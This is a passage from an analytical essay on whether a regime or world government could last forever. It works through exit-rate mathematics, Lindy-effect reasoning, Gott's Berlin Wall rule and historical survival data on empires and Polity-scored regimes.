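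Forethought's *Bootstrapping to Viatopia* describes a benign version. The leading country in AI might pause development for a month, decide that it needs another month, and extend the pause again as the reasons become clearer. A convention might likewise write a constitution for one year and then renegotiate it. One commenter on the piece objected that the two stories differ in an important way, because the entrenching government has the same motives throughout and merely uses power to gain more, whereas people who pause to reflect may change what they want. The commenter added that a series of ever-longer constitutions looks like a gradual slide into lock-in anyway.

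The point about motives is also a problem for the tyranny, because its chance of failure at each stage includes the chance that its rulers lose interest in ruling or change their goals. If value drift adds a steady 1% chance of failure at each stage, exit is eventually certain however good the police become. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman describe a group that grows surer of its values the longer it reflects, which is one way this part of the risk could shrink too.

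### What would make the failure chances shrink?

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that whenever a dominant institution noticed a mistake, it could adapt to make such mistakes less likely. Such learning could lower the exit rate, but it may not be enough by itself to make the institution last for ever. Suppose the first serious plot against a regime comes after ten years on average, and one plot in ten succeeds. After every failed plot, the regime repairs the weakness, which halves the frequency of later plots. The waits between plots then average 10, 20, 40 years and so on. The exit rate falls towards zero, but the regime is certain to end, because plots keep coming and each still has a 10% chance of success. This case is the top row of the last table.

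A regime that learns only from attacks learns more slowly as attacks become rarer. To have a chance of lasting for ever, it must also make attacks less and less likely to succeed, or find its weaknesses without waiting for someone to exploit them. If each failed plot also halved the next one's chance of success, the regime's chance of lasting for ever would return to 81%.

Opponents can learn as well, so a regime would have to keep widening its lead over them to last for ever. A commenter on *Could a ‘permanent global totalitarian state’ ever be permanent?* argued that things will always tend towards lock-in if the forces supporting the regime stay decidedly ahead of those opposing it. A steady lead would be enough for a very long tyranny, but it leaves, at best, the same small chance of an upset in each period, which makes exit certain eventually.

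In the halving case, each stage is twice as long as the last and has half the chance of failure, so the average exit rate must fall by about a factor of four each time. By the seventeenth stage it would be around two in a trillion per year. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suggest that much of the effort needed for stability is fixed, such as setting up central enforcement of international agreements. Once a society had done that, lowering the exit rate by a few more orders of magnitude might take little extra effort. They allow that other factors could instead make further reductions harder. Strict permanence needs improvements that never stop, so the difficulty of a few more orders of magnitude doesn't settle how hard it would be to achieve.

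A regime might also remove some causes of exit, for example by stopping its rulers from ageing. The exit rate from each remaining cause would still have to fall fast enough that its total over all future time is finite.

### When growing wealth buys safety

*Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) describes one case in which a danger shrinks fast enough, and derives the decline from people's choices instead of assuming it. The danger is existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or an equally complete and permanent loss of human welfare. This differs from exit, but the same finite-total condition determines whether long-run survival is possible.

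In their main model, technology A grows at a constant rate g and sets the most that people could consume. A planner chooses what fraction x of this they actually consume, and gives up the rest for safety. The chance of catastrophe per year is

δ = δ̄ × A^α × x^β

where δ̄, α and β are positive constants. Better technology raises the risk and greater sacrifice lowers it. They assume that β is larger than α, which means that the planner can always reduce the risk by holding consumption steady and devoting all further growth to safety. Without this assumption, catastrophe would be unavoidable unless consumption fell to zero.

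While people are poor, the planner sacrifices no consumption to reduce the risk, and the risk rises. Once people are rich enough, the planner starts to sacrifice consumption, and the long-run risk depends on γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. If γ is less than 1, the risk settles at a constant level above zero, and catastrophe is certain. If γ is 1, so that each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of welfare, the risk falls in proportion to 1/t, and catastrophe is still certain. If γ is greater than 1, the risk eventually falls exponentially, and humanity has a positive chance of surviving.

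The threshold comes from how the planner weighs the welfare gained by raising consumption by, say, 1% against the harm from raising the risk in proportion, which equals the risk multiplied by the value of civilisation's future. When γ is greater than 1, there is a ceiling on how good life can get, so the value of the future levels off while a further 1% of consumption becomes worth less and less. The planner therefore keeps cutting the risk. When γ is 1, an extra 1% is always worth the same and the value of the future grows linearly, so the risk at which the gain and harm balance falls as 1/t.

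In their illustration, γ is 1.5, growth is 2% a year and today's risk is about 0.1% a year. The risk peaks in roughly 25 years, and humanity has a 65% chance of surviving indefinitely. The formula for the long-run decline then implies that the risk falls by about 0.4% a year, halving roughly every 170 years. If technology grew as a power of time instead of exponentially, survival would be possible only if that power were greater than five.

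Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman apply an earlier version of this argument to lock-in, reasoning that a very rich society might find stability more tempting because it would have to give up so little for it. Its rulers wouldn't need to care about the distant future, because in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model the threshold at γ = 1 is the same however impatient the planner is. Consumption could also keep growing. In their illustration, it eventually grows by 0.8% a year, even though the fraction of potential consumption that people enjoy shrinks towards zero.

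The formula for the risk is the weak point in the case for permanence. It lets the planner push the risk as close to zero as they like by giving up enough consumption, so it assumes the risk has no floor above zero, which the sceptic disputes. Trammell and Aschenbrenner also set natural catastrophes aside. They cite an estimate that these threaten humanity with extinction at a rate below one in 870,000 per year, and they accept that a civilisation which "survives" in their sense would eventually succumb to one. In his first version of the work, written alone in 2020, Aschenbrenner warned that an eventual catastrophe may be impossible to avert if risk grows strongly with the size of the economy and research quickly yields less and less.

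If a regime freezes society and technology stops advancing while some risk remains, the model implies that the risk stays constant and catastrophe eventually becomes certain. Trammell and Aschenbrenner conclude in the abstract of a newer version, *Existential Risk and Growth* (2025), that the risk-minimising growth rate is typically above zero. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, by contrast, are especially confident that a civilisation could stay stable on Earth for millions of years, because this is compatible with complete stagnation. Both can be right, since a frozen regime that is certain to end eventually could still last that long.

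## Is a regime that has lasted a long time likely to last longer?

The calculations so far assumed a known exit rate. Nobody knows the exit rate of a real regime, but people usually know how old the regime is, and many take a long past as a sign of a long future. For some kinds of things, a longer past does go with a longer expected future, which is called the Lindy effect. If tyrannies follow it, one that has ruled for centuries will probably outlast one that took power last year.

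### From comedians to power laws

The name comes from Lindy's, a New York delicatessen where comedians gathered. In a 1964 article in *The New Republic*, Albert Goldman described a belief among the regulars that a comedian with a weekly television show would soon use up his material, so more exposure meant a shorter career. The modern idea is nearly the reverse. In 1982 the mathematician Benoît Mandelbrot gave the name "Lindy's Law" to the claim that a person's collected works, however long, "will on the average continue for an equal additional amount". Ord is unsure whether Goldman had Mandelbrot's principle in mind.

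The essayist Nassim Taleb developed the idea in his 2012 book *Antifragile*. He applied it to anything "nonperishable", meaning without a natural upper limit on its lifespan. If a book has been in print for forty years, he expects it to stay in print for another forty, and if it lasts ten more years, he then expects another fifty. He wrote that each further year "doubles the additional life expectancy", but in his example each further year adds only one year to it.

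Ord distinguishes a broad version of the effect, in which the expected remaining time merely grows with age, from narrow versions, in which it is a fixed multiple of age. The broad version holds whenever the exit rate falls steadily. The narrow versions allow only one family of survival curves. To see why, suppose a regime's expected remaining time is always a times its age, and write M(t) for the area under the survival curve beyond t. Then

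M(t)/S(t) = at

S(t) is the speed at which M(t) shrinks, so M(t) loses a fraction 1/(at) of itself per year. It must therefore be proportional to t^(−1/a), which makes S(t) proportional to t^(−(1 + 1/a)). *Technosignatures longevity and Lindy's law* (2024), a paper about how long signals from alien technology might last, includes a version of this proof adapted from Iddo Eliazar. For a regime that is now t₀ years old, the chance of reaching age t is

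(t₀/t)^α

where α = 1 + 1/a. Statisticians call this a Pareto distribution. If the average remaining time always equals the age, α is 2. If the median remaining time always equals the age, α is 1, and the regime has one chance in three of reaching three times its present age. The table applies these two values, and a third that comes up below, to a regime that is 200 years old.

| α | Median remaining time | Mean remaining time | Chance of reaching 2,000 years |
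|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (mean equals age) | 83 years | 200 years | 1% |
| 1 (median equals age) | 200 years | infinite | 10% |
| 1/2 (random walk) | 600 years | infinite | 32% |

Taleb (2011), in *Notes to the Chapter on Prophecy*, calls 2 a reasonable value for α but gives no data for it. Ord points out that the mean and median remaining lifetime can't both equal the current age, so anyone who asserts a narrow Lindy effect has to choose between them. The exit rate is α/t in every row, which falls too slowly to give the regime any chance of lasting forever.

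Many things don't follow the effect. In a 2021 blog post, *Some (mis)Understanding of life Expectancy, with some good news*, Taleb divides lifetimes into those whose expected remaining time grows with age, those whose expected remaining time shrinks, and a borderline class where it stays flat. He says that crocodiles in the wild belong to the flat class, and that people over 100 might too. Ord doubts that perishability separates these cases. Many frogs, rodents and insects are perishable, but they die mostly when young, so the survivors' expected remaining time rises over much of their lives.

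### Where the effect comes from

A regime may become harder to overthrow as it ages, for example because it learns from failed plots. Taleb explains the Lindy effect similarly, arguing that some things gain strength from the shocks they survive. Ord shows that the effect can also arise when nothing gets stronger.

One reason older regimes may be more likely to last is winnowing, in which fragile regimes tend to fall early and leave mostly sturdy ones. For example, a group of 1,000 new regimes might include 900 with a constant 10% chance of falling each year and 100 with a constant 1% chance. In the first year, the average chance of falling is 9.1%. After 20 years, about 109 fragile regimes and 82 sturdy ones remain, and the average is 6.2%. After 50 years, about 5 fragile regimes and 61 sturdy ones remain, and the average is 1.6%. The average declines because the mix of regimes changes, even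 though no individual regime becomes safer.

The same thing happens in an observer's beliefs about a single regime whose exit rate is unknown. Ord starts from a problem of Pierre-Simon Laplace's, in which an urn contains black and white balls in unknown proportions. Someone repeatedly draws a ball and puts it back, and the first n draws are all white. Laplace initially treated every proportion as equally likely. An urn with mostly black balls would almost certainly have ended the run early, so each white ball makes high proportions of black less likely. The chance that the next ball is black is 1/(n + 2), and the chance that the run lasts at least m more draws is (n + 1)/(n + m + 1). A long run therefore has about an even chance of doubling in length, even though the urn never changes.

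The Kim family has held power for 76 years, so by Laplace's rule of succession, the chance that the dynasty falls in the next year is one in 78. But the rule's starting assumption makes little sense for a new regime. It implies a 50% chance of falling in the first year if we count in years, and 92% if we count in months. After 76 years the unit hardly matters, and the chance for the next year is about 1.3% either way.

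Ord avoids the problem of units by using continuous time. He assumes a constant exit rate k that is equally likely to lie anywhere between zero and some maximum K. The observer's survival curve is then the average of all the exponential curves that these rates would produce:

S(t) = (1/K) ∫₀^K e^(−kt) dk = (1 − e^(−Kt))/(Kt) ≈ 1/(Kt)

The approximation is accurate when Kt is large. With K at 2% per year, the average rate is 1% at the start, and the regime has a 5% chance of lasting a thousand years. A regime known to have a rate of exactly 1% would have only a 0.005% chance. Nearly all of the difference comes from the possibility that k is much lower than 1%. The observer's estimate of the exit rate eventually falls like 1/t, as in the narrow Lindy effect with α = 1.

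Nicholas Dorsch (2026), in a blog post also called *The Lindy Effect*, works through a more flexible model. A gamma distribution describes the observer's initial uncertainty about the constant exit rate, and it acts like having already seen k exits in c years. Each year of survival adds one year to that record, so after t years the estimated rate is k/(c + t). With k = 1 and c = 100, the survival curve is 100/(100 + t), the same curve as for the regime in the previous section whose exit rate fell from 1% to 0.1% over 900 years. In Dorsch's model, however, the true rate stays constant and only the observer's estimate of it falls.

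Uncertainty about a regime's exit rate can lead an observer to expect an older regime to last longer, even if the rate rises with age. Ord considers exit rates that rise as a power of time, with a multiplier k that is again equally likely to lie anywhere between zero and K. If a regime's exit rate grows in proportion to its age, so that λ(t) = kt, the observer's survival curve ends up proportional to 1/t², the Pareto curve with α = 2. The observer knows that the regime is becoming more fragile every year, but should still expect it to last, on average, as long again as it has lasted so far. This stops working if the exit rate rises exponentially. Human death rates do so in later life, and we would not expect a man of 90 to live to 180, even if we knew very little about his health.

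Taleb has suggested another explanation, in which regimes also have no built-in tendency to get stronger. A regime's strength moves up and down at random, and the regime falls when its strength reaches zero. An old regime's strength is probably far from zero, so it is likely to take a long time to get back there. This gives the α = 1/2 row in the table above, where the median remaining time is three times the regime's age.

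This result holds only if the random walk is unbiased. Suppose a regime starts with 10 points of strength, gains or loses one point each year, and falls when it reaches zero. If gains and losses are equally likely, it is certain to fall eventually, but its expected duration is infinite. With a 49% chance of a gain each year, it falls after 500 years on average. With a 51% chance, it has about a 33% chance of never falling. Telling these three regimes apart from their yearly gains and losses would take a very long record.

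### A safer regime or a better-informed observer

Ord's main conclusion is that a regime becoming more robust is different from an observer learning that it was robust all along. He writes of a radioactive sample with an unknown but constant decay rate that "The change is in the observer, not in the object being observed." Survival without a failure is evidence of a low rate, but it doesn't lower the rate.

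The difference matters a great deal to anyone who opposes a regime. If the regime hardens with age, a revolt in its tenth year has a better chance than one in its five-hundredth, so waiting lowers the odds of success. If its exit rate is constant, the late revolt has the same chance as the early one, although five centuries of survival give the rebels good reason to lower their estimate of that chance. The difference also matters to a regime's supporters, who might copy the constitution of a state that has lasted a thousand years. The copy may bring much of that state's stability with it if the design was good from the start, but if the stability built up over time, the new regime will have to build up its own.

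Durations alone aren't enough to distinguish these cases, as with the two kinds of cure model. Ord suggests inspecting each object closely or running repeated experiments on a single one. Historians can do some close inspection, by checking whether a regime's police, finances or succession rules improved over time, but they can't restart the same regime repeatedly to see how long it lasts.

### Gott at the Berlin Wall

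The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott reached a Lindy rule without assuming anything about exit rates. In 1969 he visited the Berlin Wall, which was then eight years old. Caves (2000), in *Predicting Future Duration from Present Age*, quotes an account in which Gott reasoned that nothing was special about the timing of his visit, so there was a 50% chance that it fell in the middle half of the Wall's existence. The Wall would have 24 years left if the visit fell at the start of that middle half, with a quarter of its life over, and two years and eight months left if the visit fell at the end, with three quarters over. The Wall came down 20 years after his visit.

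A random moment in a thing's life has a chance X of falling within the first fraction X of that life. Gott used this to forecast that the chance of something lasting for at least another Y times its present age is 1/(1 + Y). There is a 50% chance that it will last at least as long again, and a 95% chance that its remaining time is between 1/39 of its age and 39 times its age. This is again the Pareto distribution with α = 1.

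*Longevity of the Human Spaceflight Program* (Gott 2007) reports a test on the 313 heads of state and government in power on the day in 1993 when Gott published the rule. The 95% range was right for 295 of them and wrong for 17, a success rate of 94.6%, with one case undecided. Saddam Hussein, for example, had been president of Iraq for 5,064 days and lost power 3,604 days later. The range for his remaining time in power was about four months to 541 years.

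The result is very weak evidence that political leaders follow the Lindy effect. Ord shows that when we pick the moment of observation at random, half of all things will be in the first half of their lives, whatever the pattern of their lifespans. Gott calculates that the rule should succeed for 96% of the people who were alive in 1993, even though human death rates climb steeply with age. So the rule can pass his test even for things whose expected remaining time shrinks as they get older.

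Caves's second *Predicting future duration from present age* (2008) explains what goes wrong with Gott's rule when we know a regime's age. A long-lived regime is more likely than a short-lived one to be in power when we happen to look, in proportion to how long it lasts, but the chance of catching it at exactly its present age is smaller in the same proportion. The two factors cancel, so we keep whatever we already believed about how long such regimes last, except that we can now rule out durations shorter than the present age. Gott's rule follows only if, in those earlier beliefs, the probability density of a total duration T was proportional to 1/T².

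To test Gott's confidence in his rule, Caves listed 24 dogs that belonged to people in his department and picked the six that were over ten years old. He offered to bet Gott $1,000 on each dog, at odds of two to one in Gott's favour, that it would not live to twice its age. Under Gott's rule, each dog had an even chance of living that long, so Gott stood to gain $3,000 on average. Gott declined. All six dogs died before reaching twice their age, so he would have lost every bet.

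Gott replied that the oldest dogs in a sample are special by definition, so the rule doesn't apply to them. He also says he would not use it at a wedding to forecast how long the marriage will last, because guests come to see the beginning. These exceptions cover most of the cases that matter for lock-in. The first applies when people study North Korea because its regime has lasted so long, and the second applies when people ask, on the day a world government takes power, how long it will last.

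The evidence that time in power predicts survival is better for individual leaders. Gott cites a study of 2,256 leaders by Henry Bienen and Nicolas van de Walle, which found that time already spent in power predicted further time in power better than any other variable they examined. This is an observed Lindy effect, but it could come as easily from weak leaders losing power early as from leaders strengthening their hold on power over time.

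### What an unknown rate does to the expected duration

The sceptical argument about permanence is that a constant exit rate λ gives a finite expected duration of 1/λ. If we don't know the rate, the expected duration is the average of 1/λ over all the rates we think possible, which is always longer than one divided by the average rate. It can be far longer, because a very low rate has little effect on the average rate but greatly increases the average duration.

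Take an observer who is 99% confident that a new regime's exit rate is one in 50 per year, and gives the remaining 1% to a rate of one in a million. The average rate is 1.98% per year, which would suggest an expected duration of about 50 years. The actual expected duration is

0.99 × 50 + 0.01 × 1,000,000 ≈ 10,050 years

The observer should believe that the regime's average duration is about ten thousand years, but almost all of that average comes from a possibility with only a 1% chance. The median is 35 years, so the observer should also expect the regime to fall within a lifetime.

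| Age of regime | Chance of getting this far | Credence in the low rate | Median remaining time | Mean remaining time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 1% | 35 years | 10,000 years |
| 100 years | 14% | 7% | 38 years | 69,000 years |
| 200 years | 2.8% | 36% | 75 years | 355,000 years |
| 300 years | 1.2% | 80% | 474,000 years | 803,000 years |
| 500 years | 1.0% | 99.6% | 689,000 years | 996,000 years |

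The median remaining time hardly changes over the first century, and by year 200 it has only about doubled. At about 230 years the two rates become equally likely, and soon afterwards the median jumps from centuries to hundreds of thousands of years. After 500 years the observer is almost certain that the rate is the low one, because a regime with the high rate would have had less than a 1 in 20,000 chance of lasting that long. After that, the observer learns very little from further survival for a long time, and the expected remaining time stays close to a million years.

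With Ord's uniform distribution of exit rates from zero to K, the expected duration is infinite, even though the regime is certain to exit eventually and its expected duration is finite at any particular rate above zero. The sceptic is right about each possible rate, but can conclude that the expected duration is finite overall only by ruling out rates very close to zero or giving them very little credence.

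The same mathematics appears in discounting, the practice of giving less weight to benefits that arrive further in the future. *Why the Far-Distant Future Should Be Discounted at Its Lowest Possible Rate* (Weitzman 1998) considers the case where nobody knows the right rate. If the rate is equally likely to be 1% or 5% a year, a benefit 200 years away keeps about 6.8% of its value on average. Discounting at the average rate of 3% would leave only 0.25%. The 5% case contributes almost nothing at that distance, so the 1% case determines the result, just as only the sturdiest regimes are left after several centuries. The infinite duration also has a parallel in Weitzman's later chapter *Additive Damages, Fat-Tailed Climate Dynamics, and Discounting*. In a model where climate damages continue indefinitely, a tiny probability of a discount rate close to zero makes the expected total harm approach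 infinity.

Ord warns against relying on infinite averages of this kind. They depend entirely on durations far longer than any observed, and extinction or some new cause of exit could cut those durations short. The median and other figures near the middle of the distribution are much less sensitive to extreme durations.

### Why age alone never makes a regime permanent

The chance that a regime lasts forever is the average of its chances under each hypothesis about its exit rate, weighted by credence. That chance is zero under any constant exit rate above zero, so it is also zero under any mixture of such rates, even if some are extremely low. It can be above zero only if we give some credence to the exit rate having a finite sum over all time, for instance because the rate is always exactly zero.

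We can add permanence to the two-rate example by moving 0.1% of credence from the high rate to a rate of exactly zero. After 500 years, the chance that the regime never exits has risen to 9%. This increase comes entirely from ruling out the high rate. The odds favoring a rate of one in a million over a rate of zero are still almost exactly ten to one, as they were at the start. After ten million years, the observer could be 99.95% sure that the rate is zero. An observer who gave no credence to permanence at the start would never acquire any, however long the regime survived.

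Gott also has an argument that seems to count directly against permanence. The musical *Cats* advertised itself as "Now and Forever", and he explains how he knew this was wrong. If *Cats* ran forever, nearly everyone who saw it would live more than a trillion years from now, so a person who saw it in 1993 would be in a very special position. The same reasoning would make any young regime unlikely to be permanent, whatever its design. Caves's objection applies here too. Once we know the regime's age, the supposedly special timing cancels out, and our earlier credence in permanence remains.

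A known minimum exit rate limits the Lindy effect. If the rate is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0.1% and 2% a year, a new regime's expected duration is about 160 years. Its expected remaining time rises to about 600 years after it has lasted a thousand years, and to about 920 after ten thousand. The longer the regime lasts, the more confident an observer becomes that the rate is near 0.1%, but even at that rate the expected remaining time is only a thousand years. Ord states the general condition that the effect can continue indefinitely only if rates arbitrarily close to zero are possible.

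### Prior beliefs and reference classes

Under Lindy reasoning, the longer a regime has lasted, the longer we should expect it to continue. By Gott's rule, a one-year-old world government has a one in a thousand chance of lasting 1,000 years in total, the standard Caplan used. A government that has already ruled for 1,000 years has an even chance of lasting another 1,000 and a one in a thousand chance of reaching a million.

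The forecast that a new regime will end soon is only weakly reassuring. It relies on the fact that most new things of most kinds don't last, which is a poor guide to a regime whose founders have methods of control that no earlier ruler had. The forecast for an old regime may instead be too long. The regime may have lasted for centuries because its neighbours were weak or its subjects could not communicate, and once those conditions have changed, its age is weak evidence that it will continue.

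The forecast also depends on what we count as having lasted. A new totalitarian government might be one year old, but totalitarian rule is about a century old, and states have existed for around five thousand years. Under Gott's rule, their chances of lasting another thousand years are 0.1%, 9% and 83%. These forecasts are consistent, since a form of rule can continue somewhere after any particular government has fallen. But a forecast for one government has to use that government's age, not the age of the institution it belongs to.

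Pooling different kinds of regime can also create a Lindy effect that none of them has separately. Ord gives the example of radioactive isotopes. Each isotope has a constant decay rate, so if we know which isotope an atom is, its age doesn't help predict when it will decay. In a mixture of isotopes, however, the atoms that have lasted longest are mostly the stable ones. Similarly, military juntas, monarchies and one-party states might each have a different, roughly constant exit rate. A historian who pooled them would find that age predicts survival, but someone who already knew that a regime was a junta would learn nothing from its age.

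When the exit rate is unknown, the forecast depends heavily on how likely the observer thought low rates were before seeing any evidence. Suppose two observers both think that a regime's constant exit rate is between one in a billion and 2% per year. The first treats every rate in that range as equally likely, and so puts the chance that the rate is below one in a million per year at about one in 20,000. The second gives equal credence to each order of magnitude, and so puts that chance at 41%.

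| Initial belief | Median duration when new | Mean duration when new | Median remaining at age 500 | Mean remaining at age 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every rate equally likely | 80 years | 840 years | 500 years | 7,000 years |
| Every order of magnitude equally likely | 126,000 years | 59 million years | 530,000 years | 72 million years |

Five centuries of survival lengthen both forecasts, but the observers' medians still differ by a factor of about a thousand. The regime's age is good evidence against rates well above one in 500, but almost no evidence about how far below that the rate might be. Neither way of spreading credence is obviously neutral. Gott argues that treating orders of magnitude equally (for durations rather than rates) is right when we know nothing about the scale involved. Caves accepts something close to this for things with no identifiable time scale, but he thinks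 human institutions nearly always have one. For regimes, the obvious candidates are a ruler's lifespan and the time one generation takes to replace another.

More data would reduce the influence of these starting beliefs. When Bill Clinton had been president for 127 days, Gott forecast from that figure alone that Clinton would stay in office for between 3 and 4,953 more days. Using the terms of earlier presidents narrowed the range to between 72 and 4,295 days, and adding the constitutional rules and the chances of re-election and death narrowed it to between 226 and 2,796. Clinton left after 2,795 more days. Ord makes a similar point about human lifespans. Once we have a table of deaths for millions of people, one person's survival to a given age barely changes our view of how death rates work. No such table exists for an unprecedented kind of regime, so a forecast has to rest mainly on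 what could bring the regime down and how often that is likely to happen.

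## What do past states and regimes show about exit rates?

Forecasts based on a regime's age depend heavily on the observer's prior beliefs. For ordinary states, history provides a better starting point, because hundreds of them have ended in the last five thousand years. Several researchers have compiled the lifespans of states and empires to see how the exit rate changes with age. Most find a roughly constant rate, but the largest study finds that the rate rises for about two centuries and then levels off. In nearly all of these studies, an exit means the end of a particular state, even if another ruler of the same kind then took over its people.

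### Empires that don't seem to age

In the best-known study, Samuel Arbesman (2011) analysed 41 empires from between 3000 BCE and 600 CE. Their lifespans roughly followed the exponential curve that a constant exit rate produces. The mean lifespan was about 220 years, which corresponds to an exit rate of 0.45% per year. In *On the Life Cycle of Empires*, Ciliberti (2025) checked this result on 168 empires from the past five thousand years, defining an empire as any political entity in which one ruling polity enforces its laws on others.

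If the exit rate is constant, the standard deviation of the lifespans in such a list should equal the mean, and the median should be 69% of the mean. Ciliberti's empires have a mean of 298 years, a standard deviation of 310 and a median of 210, close to the predicted 207. About six of the 168 should last more than a thousand years, and five did: Elam in Iran, the Pandyan dynasty in southern India, the Roman and Byzantine Empires, and the Republic of Venice. Elam and the Pandyans are harder to explain, because each lasted around two thousand years. At a constant rate, only about one such list in five would include even one empire that old. Perhaps a few empires were sturdier than the rest, or perhaps each of these two entries combines several successive states.

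Harper, in *The Pattern of Agrarian Civilization Survivorship and Its Consequences*, also finds a constant exit rate, of 0.35% per year, among 87 civilisations from 3000 BCE to 1000 CE. He gives their half-life as about 82 years, but this rate implies about 198. Harper reports that Anders Sandberg also concluded in 2023 that civilisations don't age as such, although they may create new dangers for themselves by changing their surroundings.

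Harper's fitted curve starts at 107 civilisations, although his list contains only 87, and doesn't drop to 87 until year 58. It can match the later numbers only if few civilisations fell before then. This hints that the exit rate was lower for young civilisations than for older ones.

A second chapter by Harper, *A Survivorship Pattern of Civilizations and Its Consequences*, uses the same 87 civilisations but reaches the opposite conclusion, that civilisations, like people, face a low risk of ending for most of their lives and a steeply rising risk at the end. This looks like an error. The chapter's survival curve shows about 37 civilisations surviving after 950 years, but the curve Harper fits to the ranked lifespans implies that only about three lasted that long. The chapter also gives a half-life of about 840 years, while the median in the same ranking is about 240.

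The good fit to a constant rate is also weaker evidence than it seems. If the exit rate of empires doubled from 0.2% to 0.4% per year over their first two centuries and then stayed there, their mean lifespan would be about 293 years. Their survival curve would stay within about 7 percentage points of the curve for a constant rate with the same mean. With 168 empires, the statistical test that Ciliberti used rejects a constant rate only if the gap exceeds about 10 points, and with Arbesman's 41 the gap would have to exceed about 21. Ciliberti acknowledges that passing the test doesn't prove that the rate is constant. These lists rule out an exit rate that rises with age as steeply as the human death rate, but not a moderate rise.

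### States that grow more fragile for two centuries

In *The vulnerability of aging states* (2023), Scheffer, van Nes and colleagues applied survival analysis to 324 premodern states from the MOROS database. They also used Seshat, a historical database with entries on 291 societies. In both, a state's risk of ending rose over its first two centuries and then "plateaued at a high level", according to some of the researchers, quoted in Resilience's *States have a shelf life of about 200 years* (2024). The pattern was similar for European states, early American civilisations and Chinese dynasties, according to Washington State University's *Aging societies more vulnerable to collapse* (2023).

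A second kind of evidence comes from the speed of recovery. Systems close to a tipping point often take longer to recover from disturbances, and Resilience describes this pattern among the Pueblo societies of what is now the south-western United States. They went through crises around the years 700, 890, 1145 and 1285, in which population and maize production fell and violence rose. They recovered more slowly each time. This suggests that the societies were weakening, but four crises in one region can't show how common the pattern is.

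The risk after a state's first two centuries matters more for permanence. A person's risk of dying keeps doubling every few years, so nobody lives to 150. The risk to states stops rising, which, as *The vulnerability of aging states* puts it, allows "some to persist for millennia". But even a constant risk adds up over time. If the risk levelled off at 0.4% per year, only about one in 1,300 of the states that reached 200 years would reach 2,000. A plateau of this kind provides the minimum exit rate that the sceptical argument requires, and that minimum is high.

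*A Generalized Gompertz Law for the Rise and Fall of Empires* might appear to show something closer to human ageing, since actuaries use the name "Gompertz" for a death rate that rises exponentially with age. But its authors, Roman, Jayakumar and Wiesner (2026), model how much territory an empire holds, not its chance of ending. If x is territory and t is time measured from the empire's peak, their equation is

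x′(t) = r × x(t) × (1 − e^(αt))

where r and α are positive constants. The term e^(αt) stands for the growing burden of administration and coordination. Before the peak it is less than 1 and the empire expands. Afterwards it is greater than 1 and the empire shrinks. Because the burden keeps growing whatever the rulers do, the equation itself guarantees decline.

The curve fits the territory of fourteen empires well, from the Mongols to Nazi Germany. However, Roman and colleagues chose empires that had a single expansionist project and no major institutional resets. They leave out Rome, Byzantium and the Ottomans, whose long histories of adaptation don't fit one rise and fall. Those empires are among the most informative cases on whether a state can renew itself. The fit also depends on smoothing. For example, the Portuguese Empire's sudden loss of 90% of its area between 1820 and 1822 was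 real, since Brazil declared independence in 1822, but Roman and colleagues attribute it to the way the sources report dates and smooth it away.

In Ciliberti's larger sample, which measures an empire's size by the number of modern countries it covered, empires that lasted more than three centuries typically shrank during the last fifth of their lives. Shorter-lived ones grew to their maximum size and stayed there until they collapsed. An empire's size is therefore an unreliable sign of how close it is to exit.

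### From a transition table to a regime's lifetime

A tyranny and the state it rules need not end together, so data on political regimes are more relevant to lock-in than data on states. *Quantifying the 'end of history' through a Bayesian Markov-chain approach* (Klimm, 2022) follows regimes in 193 countries from 1800 to 2018, using the Polity scores, which rate governments from −10 (full autocracy) to +10 (full democracy).

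Klimm first counts how often a country with each score moved to each of the 21 possible scores in the following year. He turns the counts into a table of probabilities. A full autocracy, for example, has a 97.5% chance of keeping its score for another year. From the table he calculates how long a country takes, on average, to get from one score to another group of scores. He introduces the method with a small invented table:

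| This year | Autocracy next year | Mixed regime next year | Democracy next year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autocracy | 70% | 20% | 10% |
| Mixed regime | 40% | 50% | 10% |
| Democracy | 0% | 10% | 90% |

Let a be the average number of years before an autocracy first becomes a democracy, and m the same for a mixed regime. In either case one year passes, and the country then continues from wherever it has landed:

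a = 1 + 0.7a + 0.2m

m = 1 + 0.4a + 0.5m

Once a country becomes a democracy, it adds no more time to the wait. The solution is a = m = 10 years. This is longer than the 3.3 years that an autocracy in this table remains an autocracy at a stretch, because it often moves to a mixed regime and then back to autocracy. Similar equations give an average of 15 years for a democracy to become an autocracy.

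The real table gives more equations, but the method is the same. A full autocracy takes 84 years on average to reach a score above zero, and a full democracy takes 337 years to reach one below zero. The medians are 69 and 244 years. Fewer than 1% of full autocracies would last 287 years, while the share of full democracies still surviving would take 1,450 years to fall that low.

This evidence suggests that autocracy is less durable than democracy, but the data come mostly from two centuries in which democracy spread, so Klimm thinks they probably exaggerate the chance of moving towards democracy. He also treats countries as independent, although many regimes changed together in the 1930s and again when the Soviet bloc fell. A few international upheavals may therefore account for much of the apparent evidence from 193 separate countries.

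The study can't provide evidence against the possibility of a permanent autocracy, because its method assumes that the exit rate is above zero. For each score, Klimm adds the equivalent of one imaginary year of data, spread evenly over all 21 outcomes, so that every possible change has some chance of happening. If full autocracies had gone a thousand country-years without changing, their estimated chance of changing would still be about 0.1% a year. The adjustment is sensible when data are sparse, since an event that hasn't happened yet may still be possible.

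Klimm's table also assumes that a regime's age makes no difference. He tested whether using a country's scores over the previous few years, up to seven, would improve the predictions, and found that the current score alone gave the best model. This is only weak evidence that age doesn't matter, because the test penalises complexity, and with 21 scores, a table based on two years of history would have 8,820 free probabilities instead of 420. If autocracies became slightly less likely to end with each decade they lasted, the test could easily miss it.

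Cherif and Barley (2010), in *Cliophysics*, let the exit rate vary with a regime's age and found that the pattern differed widely between countries. They fitted a separate curve to each of 48 African countries, using Polity data from 1946 to 2008. The rate rose and then fell in 24 countries, fell and then rose in 14, and moved in only one direction in the other ten. Madagascar and Tanzania were among the few where it fell steadily. Cherif and Barley describe both as relatively stable, though Madagascar's president lost power in an army-backed takeover in 2009, the year after the data end. Chance alone could produce much of the variety between countries, because each curve had three adjustable numbers and was fitted to only about six regimes on average (roughly 295 in total).

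### Emperors who survived their first years

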